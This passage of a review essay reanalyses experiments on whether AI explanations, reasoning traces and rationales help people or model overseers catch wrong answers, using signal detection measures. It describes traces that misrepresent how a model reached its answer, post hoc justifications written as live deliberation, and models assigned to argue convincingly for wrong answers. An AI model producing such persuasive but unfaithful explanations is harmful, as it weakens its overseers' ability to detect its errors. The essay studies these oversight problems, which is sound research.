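The explanations mostly highlighted words or showed similar examples, and none was a paragraph like the one about fingerprints. Three of the 16 conditions showed highlights or examples without the AI's answer, and a fourth only stated how accurate the AI was. In 15 of the 16, different people answered with and without the AI, so Berger and his colleagues had to compare the groups to infer how many people had changed their minds.

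Guo and her colleagues had earlier reanalysed the law school admission questions from Bansal's study. They compared participants with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often, but always in the cases where it has the greatest advantage over the person. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, which fits Bansal's suspicion of overreliance, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The analysis exaggerates the shortfall because its ideal decision-maker comes close to knowing the right answers in advance, although Guo and her colleagues say that a more cautious version supported the same conclusions.

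### Limits of the method

Most experiments give each person too few answers for a reliable individual d′. Participants in the experiment by Kim and her colleagues saw four wrong answers each, and many people will accept all four. The z-value for 100% is infinite, so researchers adjust the rates. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of responses counted and 1 to the total. Accepting four out of four then becomes 90%, and accepting three out of four becomes 70%. This one-answer difference changes d′ by about 0.76, which is more than the d′ of the evaluators without explanations in the worked example.

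Pooling everyone's answers avoids this but introduces another error. If two evaluators each have a d′ of 1.05, but one is very lenient (c = −1) and the other very strict (c = 1), their pooled acceptance rates are about 63% for right answers and 37% for wrong ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.65. An explanation that made the two respond more alike would raise the pooled d′ even if neither had become a better judge. All the values calculated here from published percentages have this weakness. Statistical models that estimate each person's threshold and the overall effect together work better, but they require the individual responses.

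The formulas also assume that the impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, use an alternative called A′, which doesn't require bell curves. It ranges from 0.5 (no discrimination) to 1 (perfect discrimination). In the worked example, A′ is 0.67 without an explanation, 0.66 with explanation A and 0.79 with explanation B, so the conclusion is the same.

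In practice d′ and c don't separate perfectly either. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were AI-written after being told that either 20% or 80% were. Changing the stated percentage should change only the threshold, but d′ also changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. If people behave similarly, a small change in d′ between two conditions may mean very little.

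Experiments with reasoning traces and trials with clinicians often report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which is enough to calculate d′ and c. But only studies with an answer-only condition can show what the explanation changed. Cai and colleagues also gave their AI judges an empty explanation, a control that Eiband and colleagues had suggested. This made the judges slightly less willing to accept the answer (c rose by 0.08), so the mere presence of an explanation didn't account for the effect.

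Recording people's answers before they see the AI's, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did, may change the result. Buçinca and her colleagues used this as one method of reducing overreliance, so experiments that require it may understate how much explanations mislead people who only read the AI's answer. The size of this effect is uncertain. In a study of rearrest predictions that Guo and her colleagues reanalysed, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction were not clearly more accurate than people who saw it straight away.

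## Experiments that show people a model's real errors

A natural error is a wrong answer that a model gave by itself, along with its explanation. Users meet these errors in practice, and several research groups have collected some and shown them to people. Models tend to go wrong on questions that people also find hard, so a comparison group without explanations is especially important. What that group saw differs a good deal between experiments. All the experiments used short explanations addressed to the reader, not reasoning traces.

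### Before chatbots

The study by Bansal and colleagues (posted in 2020, presented in 2021) is now mostly of historical interest, but it set the goal for much of the later work. That goal is complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. To give this a fair chance, the researchers used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Its advice produced the gain, but explanations added nothing further because they made participants more likely to agree with the advice whether it was right or wrong.

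ChatGPT could write a paragraph in defence of any verdict, and researchers soon tested whether its paragraphs would do any better than coloured highlights.

### Checking facts with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims such as "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons" were true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia to try to fool people. The researchers selected 200 claims, half true and half false, that each took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to check.

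Each participant judged whether 20 claims were true or false, in one of five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten paragraphs that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia. The third saw a verdict from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, with a short explanation based on the same paragraphs. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The last group saw a contrastive explanation, with one paragraph from the model on why the claim was true and another on why it was false, but no verdict.

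Across all claims, people were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But ChatGPT's verdicts were wrong for 22% of the claims, and the results change when those claims are counted separately.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
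|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. When asked how they had decided, many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they went with ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

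This is probably the most cited evidence that plausible explanations mislead people, but it is weaker than it looks. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the drop from 49% to 35% combines the effects of being told a wrong answer and reading an argument for it. The wrong answer alone might have caused most of the drop. The groups were also small, and each person saw only four or five wrong explanations on average. Based on the published standard deviations, the drop is about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. The evidence is stronger for the difference between the explanation (35%) and the contrastive explanation (56%).

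The passages weren't a perfect safeguard either, because the search had missed some of the evidence needed for nearly a fifth of the claims. On those claims, ChatGPT was right 68% of the time, compared with 80% when the evidence was complete, and people did worse as well. If an explanation draws on retrieved documents, those documents tend to be least helpful when the explanation is wrong.

People's accuracy was 8 points higher with the explanation than with the passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points lower when it was wrong, so the explanation helps more than the passages only when the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. At 78%, people did nearly equally well with either.

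The contrastive explanation removed most of the overreliance, but people also gave up many correct answers, because ChatGPT could often argue well for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT's supporting paragraph repeated that he ranked third, and its opposing paragraph gave the correct rank, fifth. A reader with no other information would have little basis for choosing between the two paragraphs.

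Signal detection analysis suggests the same. If a judgment counts as acceptance whenever it matches ChatGPT's verdict, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.74 with the ordinary explanation and 0.76 with the contrastive one, while the response criterion (c) rose from −0.76 to −0.23. With the contrastive explanation, people were less inclined to side with ChatGPT but hardly better at noticing when it was wrong. On these figures, the contrastive explanation would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time.

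Si and colleagues also looked at how some people rejected wrong explanations. In 41% of these cases, the explanation had contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant commented, "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim."

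### Sources and self-contradictions

Kim and colleagues followed up on both checking against outside sources and noticing contradictions. In their large experiment, the researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify the wrong answers, so these weren't strictly natural errors. They had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT for three questions each, and the mistakes in that study were ChatGPT's own.

ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases. People ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in 9 of the 13, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 they reported when they agreed with a right answer. The researchers then had them try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases.

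Checking sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times despite an error by ChatGPT, and in 7 of these they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until they checked the sources and found the mistake. Like the fingerprint error, this was a false assumption that nothing on the page contradicted. The study had 16 people and no comparison group, so these findings are tentative.

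In an experiment with 308 people, half of the AI's responses came with links to three web pages. The researchers recorded whether people clicked the links, how long they took and how confident they were, and asked how much each response had helped them decide. Participants weren't told whether the answers were right, so they couldn't work out during the experiment that the AI was wrong half the time.

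When responses had no explanation, adding links cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. That takes d′ from −0.33 to 0.15 and leaves c almost unchanged, so the links made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones without making them more lenient. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers back to 76.9%, which undid most of the improvement on those answers.

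Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5% when responses had no links. People chose whether to click, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap. The linked pages were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and her colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links might do harm by making a wrong answer look better supported.

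Two other explanations contradicted themselves as plainly as the one about Brazil's population. According to one, skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, but the figures it gave were 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. According to the other, the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't bear live young, but it also mentioned echidnas, which lay eggs too. People still accepted these three wrong answers around 70% of the time, close to the 73% for wrong answers with no explanation. So the contradictions seem to have removed the explanations' persuasive effect without making people much warier than a bare answer would.

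People still rated self-contradicting explanations as fairly good justifications for the answer, giving them 5.13 out of seven. Consistent explanations got 5.59, and wrong answers without an explanation got about 3.4.

### When checking is cheap

The main evidence on the other side is the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Their cost-benefit account of checking can be simplified to one condition. A person checks an answer if

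p × q × B > C

where p is how likely the person thinks it is that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that checking would reveal the error, B is what catching it is worth, and C is the effort of checking.

Suppose catching an error is worth ten minutes of someone's time, they think the answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and checking would catch a mistake half the time if there were one. Then checking is worth one minute to them. If it takes two and a half minutes, as reading the Wikipedia passages did, they will sensibly skip it. An explanation that cuts the effort to 30 seconds makes checking worthwhile. But if the same explanation sounds so competent that they think the chance of error is only 5%, checking is worth just 15 seconds and they will skip it again.

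An explanation can therefore increase or reduce overreliance, and the account predicts a reduction only where the effort the explanation saves people outweighs the suspicion it removes. Helena Vasconcelos illustrates the point about effort in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). If a professor does something complicated and then explains it in a complicated way, she says, the explanation isn't much help.

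Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability is mainly about q. They hold that explanations rarely produce complementary performance because most of them leave q low. The fact-checking experiment fits their view. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, and people who read its explanations were right 74% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by copying every verdict.

This argument becomes circular if researchers call an explanation verifiable only after finding that it helped. The maze experiments avoid this because the researchers set the difficulty and the payments before measuring overreliance.

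Another result appears to contradict those experiments. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions, but that the benefit vanished as decisions got harder. With the mazes, explanations helped on the hard ones instead. I think "hard" covers two things here. A large maze is hard because the search is long, but a proposed route stays easy to check, so an explanation saves more effort as the maze grows. A decision can also be hard because the person wouldn't recognise the right answer on seeing it. An explanation that shows what influenced the AI then gives them nothing to compare with their own judgment, and q falls towards zero. Most factual questions people ask a chatbot are hard in this second way, since they ask because they don't know the answer.

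### Evidence one click away

If the effort of checking matters, putting the evidence beside the answer should help. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 crowdworkers, using claims that fact-checking sites such as Snopes had investigated. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open-weight language model, judged each claim true or false from two documents. Participants saw the claim, the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage, and could open either document with one click.

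One group saw only that. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, for example because the two documents disagreed. The model made the errors itself, but the researchers picked the eight claims so that it was right on four and wrong on four, and they lightly edited the explanations.

In a pilot, the evidence was so useful that people read the documents, decided for themselves and ignored the AI. Warren and her colleagues therefore stopped asking participants to judge each claim true or false and instead had them choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim.

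Participants used wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. For right verdicts, the corresponding rates were 72.8%, 76.1% and 71.4%. Neither set of differences was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to overreliance when people have the evidence at hand.

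That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. Explaining the verdict raised acceptance of wrong verdicts by 4 points, compared with the 4.6-point increase that Kim and her colleagues found for responses without links. With 69 people in each of the two groups and four wrong verdicts per person, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. The result is therefore consistent with both no harm and a harm of the size found earlier.

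The overall rate is also low partly because of the options people had. "Do more research" is easy to choose when they never have to do the research, and choosing it doesn't necessarily mean they spotted an error. The 35.5% here and the 78.2% in the experiment with the odd facts therefore measure different things, and only the changes within each experiment are comparable.

The next table compares those changes, including the ones for the fact-checking group that had Wikipedia passages. Each arrow goes from the result without an explanation to the result with one, and d′ and c are calculated from the pooled percentages.

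| What people had besides the explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% | −0.33 → −0.17 | −0.61 → −0.86 |
| Kim and colleagues: answer and links | 73.4% → 79.9% | 68.2% → 76.9% | 0.15 → 0.10 | −0.55 → −0.79 |
| Si and colleagues: Wikipedia passages | 79% → 87% | 46% → 57% | 0.91 → 0.95 | −0.35 → −0.65 |
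| Warren and colleagues: verdict and documents | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% | 0.98 → 0.98 | −0.12 → −0.22 |

The third row is the least clean comparison, because the people who had only the passages didn't see ChatGPT's verdict, so their "acceptance" only means that their own judgment matched it. Still, in all four rows people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones when they had a written explanation, and in three of the rows d′ hardly changed. Evidence seems to determine how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the explanation mostly makes them more willing to accept an answer. Berger and colleagues found no such consistent shift in their much larger reanalysis, but it included no written arguments of this kind.

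People also looked at less evidence when they were given explanations. Warren and colleagues report that 83% of the group without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups that had them. People who trusted the AI more tended to base their decisions on its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found a similar change in attention among people who plan nurses' shifts. Explanations drew their eyes away from the shift plan they were deciding about. The planners liked having the explanations, and four of them linked the explanations to being more willing to act on the advice, but they didn't accept more of it or feel more confident. In both studies, the explanation replaced some checking without any clear effect on the decisions.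 That is harmless if the explanation is as good as the evidence it replaces, but people can't know whether it is without looking at the evidence.

### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

Crowdworkers judging trivia have little at stake. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied the question at an organisation with real decisions to make, MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. The experiment used 48 entries to its 2024 challenge on global health equity. The 228 evaluators, 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 volunteers from a wider community, made 3,002 decisions on whether an entry met the standard for the next round.

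The experiment had three conditions. Evaluators worked without AI, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or saw that recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers assigned each person at random to two of the three. The fact-checking experiment had no condition like the second, in which people saw only the AI's answer.

Evaluators who had the AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, particularly when it recommended rejection. Rationales increased compliance further, especially when they were persuasive and consistent across criteria. Decisions were better with AI than without, but no better with rationales than with recommendations alone.

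*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, has several versions that differ. The 2024 version reported that rationales made no difference when the AI recommended passing an entry or failed it on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts. When the AI failed an entry on subjective criteria, people followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. This held for experts as well as volunteers, which suggests that expertise may not protect people, though trials with doctors test this more directly.

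That version also reported that evaluators who clicked more on a recommendation to reject an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with a rationale. The researchers took this as a sign of closer scrutiny, but people who already doubted a recommendation may simply have clicked around more before overruling it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary for managers, went further and described evaluators with AI as "more discerning" because they rejected more entries, though rejecting more entries doesn't show that they judged them better.

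The newest version seems to have dropped the hopeful interpretation. Wright (2026) quotes it in a trade-press report, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. According to Wright, recommendations alone improved decision quality and rationales did not. The rationales reduced "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a wrong recommendation. Evaluators also turned down more entries that an expert panel thought should advance. The two findings can both be true if people who look closely overrule the AI more often but rationales lead fewer people to look closely.

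The size of the effect is less clear. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's blog post about the same version, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54% for evaluators working without it. If those second-hand figures are right, most of the influence came from the AI's recommendation, and the rationale mattered mainly for rejections. That would fit the experiment with the odd facts, where most people accepted the wrong answers even without an explanation.

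These findings about quality come from comparing evaluators with a panel of experts (four, by Okoone's account), and nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have worked. If the panel missed a real flaw in an entry, an evaluator who followed GPT-4 in rejecting it would be counted as wrong. Random errors by the panel would also shrink any real difference in quality between the conditions. The lack of improvement from rationales is therefore less certain than the rise in compliance, which can be measured without knowing who was right.

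## Experiments that show people the model's reasoning trace

None of the experiments in the previous section showed people a reasoning trace, although many chatbots now display some version of one. DeepSeek shows the raw text, while other developers show only a summary. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models write a separate commentary for the user. Palod and colleagues suspect that a model may write such commentary after reaching an answer, which would make it a post hoc justification that looks like a trace. The screen doesn't show whether the user is reading raw text, a summary or commentary.

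### What a trace records

Models generally answer more accurately when they write a trace first, but the trace does not necessarily describe how they reached the answer, as with Gemini's incompatible arguments about the Ajay River. Readers can also misinterpret a trace that did influence the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 had written for 15 school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

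They then asked 80 people, nearly all of them graduates, to pick which of four sentences had influenced a later one. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence in which the model noted the distance. Deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the question, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did.

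The test is narrow. A sentence can state something essential and still have no influence if the same fact appears elsewhere, so a person could follow the argument and still fail the test. Scores also differed by model, with 38% for DeepSeek's traces and 21% for Qwen's.

An evaluator who can follow a proof line by line and confirm that it holds doesn't need to know whether the model really found the answer that way. One who can't has to treat the trace as evidence of careful work. That inference fails if the trace isn't a true record of how the model reached its answer, or if careful-looking traces often end in wrong answers. Palod and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

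### Hard exam problems

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow the working but not check the answer independently. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each one eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for engineering institutes in India. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents per correct judgment, on top of a $3 payment.

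The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the raw trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, or one of two explanations by DeepSeek V3, a post hoc justification or a two-sided explanation. R1 generated the wrong answers and the traces.

Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted equals 100% plus the share of right answers accepted, minus twice the accuracy. For the answer-only group, that is 100 + 60.9 − 2 × 53.8, or 53.3%.

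| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Post hoc justification | 75.0% | 58.4% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The researchers conclude that traces and post hoc justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't fit that conclusion well. People who saw the trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often, and wrong answers only 2 points more often. Their d′ was slightly higher than the two-sided group's, and both groups were right about 60.4% of answers. The paper also reports a separate, slightly different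 set of acceptance rates, in which the trace did not increase acceptance of wrong answers (54.2% without it and 54.0% with it).

Palod and colleagues also write that traces and justifications significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their figures this share was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with the trace. They attribute the answer-only group's high share to the participants' limited knowledge, though the other groups had the same limitation.

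The trace and the post hoc justification do seem to have a persuasive effect. Both lowered the threshold c by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while the summary and the two-sided explanation hardly moved it. Someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting errors would therefore prefer the two-sided explanation to the trace, even though the two have nearly the same d′. Someone who weighs both kinds of mistake equally would do better with the trace than with the bare answer whenever the AI is right more than about 11% of the time. For the post hoc justification, that figure is 27%, close to the 29% in the experiment by Kim and her colleagues.

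None of these differences in d′ is reliable, though. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers and 100 of right ones. If every judgment were independent, the standard error of the difference between two groups' d′ would be about 0.26. The gap between the trace and the bare answer is about 1.5 times that, and the gap between the trace and the two-sided explanation is a negligible 0.04. The real uncertainty is larger, because each person made four judgments and those aren't independent. The researchers would have needed roughly 90 people in each group to have a good chance of confirming a gap as wide as the one between the trace and the bare answer. The data therefore neither establish that traces inform people nor support the claim that they don't.

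Participants rated whether each explanation had helped them understand the AI. The published percentages imply that people accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they called the trace helpful and about 22% when they didn't. For post hoc justifications, the figures were 60% and 50%. Traces might help people judge answers because they include the model's hesitations and corrections, and a muddled trace may have put readers off. But the contrast was nearly as wide for summaries (71% and 18%), which leave the hesitations out, so perhaps people distrust reasoning they can't follow. Participants also gave the rating after judging the answer, and may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

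### Errors planted in the reasoning

Researchers can also test whether people read reasoning critically by planting an error in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each saw one picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. GPT-4V wrote the reasoning, and the researchers checked that it was sound. In some cases they removed an important step, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that wasn't in the picture. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

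| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest flaw to notice, as the fingerprint example would suggest. They also seem to be the most common flaw in practice. Steps were missing from roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning that six models wrote without any planted errors, based on another model's judgments, which two people spot-checked.

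People who noticed a planted error gave the system a trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, and agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. When the reasoning had a missing step, more than half of readers didn't notice, and in 27.5% of cases the reader missed the error and also rated agreement or trust at five or higher. That figure was about half as large for contradictions and invented details.

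The researchers didn't control who noticed an error, and they caution that their data don't show that agreement makes people less attentive. Someone who already agreed with the verdict may have read less closely. People were more suspicious of verdicts that conflicted with the benchmark's label, which reflects its annotators' opinions. They reported errors in 27% of the sound reasoning behind such verdicts, compared with 4% when the verdict matched the label. Some of those reports may have been right, since reasoning that ends in a doubtful verdict has probably gone wrong somewhere.

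People were also less likely to report an error when the reasoning sounded confident. When it included phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% reported one, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording, yet ratings of trust hardly changed. Ordinary readers would probably notice errors less often than this, because the question suggested to participants that there might be one. The experiment also had no group that saw only the answer, so it can't show whether the reasoning made anyone more likely to accept a verdict.

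A smaller experiment had much better results. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic questions in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error. With plain step-by-step working, people located the error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in only 7.7% of the sound solutions. When the solution began with a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1% of errors and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of sound solutions. Even so, slightly more people preferred this format overall (26%, against 22% for plain working).

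The easy questions explain much of this success. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, and the solutions averaged about four steps. A calculation error is easy to spot in four lines of school arithmetic. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with the error and some without, so they could find it by comparing versions. Each person judged each format only once, so the percentages are based on a few dozen judgments at most. The experiment is good evidence that people can use visible working on problems they could have solved themselves, but it has little bearing on exam problems they couldn't solve.

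### Reasoning and what only the person knows

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether evaluators who have information that the AI lacks still use it after reading the AI's reasoning. In the experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. They saw ten past decisions, then judged candidates from scores for education and experience. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned money for each correct decision.

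After 20 candidates, participants also received a score for personality fit, supposedly from interviews. This score counted for more than either of the others in the formula that determined the right answers. The AI never had it, and the researchers told participants so. One group saw a message that the AI was thinking, followed by its recommendation. A second group also read one paragraph of reasoning, and a third read three.

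In the second half, people's final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with one paragraph and 81.7% with three. All three groups became more accurate once they had the personality score, by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with one paragraph and 15.0 with three. The researchers conclude that the reasoning led people to trust the AI too much and make less use of what they alone knew.

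The increase in agreement is convincing, since it appeared among people who had already committed to an answer and knew what the AI was missing. It was also about the same whether people read one paragraph of reasoning or three, so length probably wasn't the cause. The loss of knowledge is less certain, because it is a difference between two improvements. In the first half, the AI was usually the better judge, and reading its reasoning made people slightly more accurate. A group that starts higher has less room to improve, so a smaller gain doesn't by itself mean that people made worse decisions. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations would help settle this and make it possible to calculate d′.

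The researchers had a model rewrite Gemini 2.5 Pro's original reasoning because it was too long, so participants didn't read a raw trace either. In the prompt for the longer version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, in the first person, as if the writer were still working things out. One paragraph justified rejecting the current candidate on the grounds that a past candidate with better education and the same experience hadn't got the job. Participants were therefore reading a post hoc justification written as live deliberation. Commercial systems that rewrite their traces for display may produce something similar, but the result is weak evidence about the raw text that DeepSeek shows.

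### Language models as the readers

Developers increasingly use one model to check another's work, and the checker often reads an account of how the work was done. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer accounts change the checker's judgment. They built 19 tasks from restaurant reviews. In one, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with a reasonable price, good food and good service. An assistant recommended either a suitable restaurant or one that failed a single requirement. When the restaurant failed a requirement, the evidence always included a review that showed the failure.

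Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B acted as overseers. They saw the recommendation with no trace, with a four-step summary, or with a detailed account that went through each requirement. The longest trace also included a claim to have rechecked the requirement that the restaurant failed. The researchers wrote these traces from templates, so the traces were not a record of any model's reasoning.

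The overseers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations regardless of the trace, but they accepted 61% of the right ones with no trace, 50% with the summary and 40% with either of the longer versions. Their sensitivity (d′) stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, while their response criterion (c) rose from 0.94 to 1.58, with the researchers' sign reversed so that a higher value means less readiness to accept. The researchers estimate that the detailed trace would be worth including only if a missed error were about fifteen times as bad as a false rejection.

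Most of the change came from the three open-weight models. Qwen wrongly rejected 58% of good recommendations when shown no trace and 96% when shown the longest one, whereas the rates for the two Claude models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. A common objection was that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews removed that objection and cut false rejections considerably, but the three open-weight models still rejected more as the trace grew.

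The overseers shifted the opposite way from people, who mostly became readier to accept answers when they saw a trace or a written explanation. The overseers' d′ stayed roughly the same, as it did in most of the comparisons with people in the previous section, but this result is less informative here because they were already catching nearly every error. They could always see the damning review, so a trace had little chance of hiding anything from them.

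The difference probably comes more from the task than from whether the reader is a person or a model. Chen and her colleagues told the overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims, and a longer list of claims gives a reader in that role more to doubt. The models that Cai and colleagues tested on questions about images became more lenient when they read justifications, as people do. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected plausibility ratings from people and models on the same 200 commonsense questions and answers. Arguments for or against an answer changed both groups' ratings, and the models' ratings changed more.

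*Critical or Compliant?* also gave the same flawed reasoning to six models, and missing steps were the hardest error for them to catch, as they were for people. When asked generally to look for errors, the models caught 31% of the missing steps. When the prompt listed the types of error, they caught 79%, with false alarms on 20% of the sound reasoning. When asked specifically about missing steps, they caught 90%, but with false alarms on half the sound reasoning. The study didn't test the list on people.

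## Assigned wrong answers compared with errors a model makes by itself

To test whether explanations help wrong answers get accepted, Si and colleagues collected mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own, while Kim and colleagues chose the wrong answers themselves and had ChatGPT justify them. Researchers cite both kinds of experiment as evidence that plausible explanations mislead people, but the two can give quite different results.

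### What each design is good for

Assigning wrong answers lets researchers have a model defend the right answer to a question in one session and the wrong answer in another, so a difference between the two can't come from the question. They can also make half the answers wrong. If they relied on the mistakes of an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would need about 5,000 judgments to get 500 of wrong answers. Researchers plant errors in the AI advice they show to doctors for much the same reasons.

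Assigning wrong answers makes an experiment less realistic. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that evaluators often know which answer a real system gave and may assume that the system is competent, since otherwise nobody would pay them to evaluate it. That assumption might be why they accept wrong answers. A real system's answer is usually good evidence because the system is usually right, but an advocate's answer is no evidence if researchers assign it the wrong one half the time.

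An answer-only control group works with either design, but the results apply to different sets of wrong answers.

### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues assigned the answers and included the control group in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). They showed 589 Americans 20 true or false news headlines each. People rated a headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong, and participants weren't told until the end that some of the feedback was deceptive. According to an earlier version, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (2024), 300 participants saw an explanation with each verdict and 289 saw only "This is true" or "This is false".

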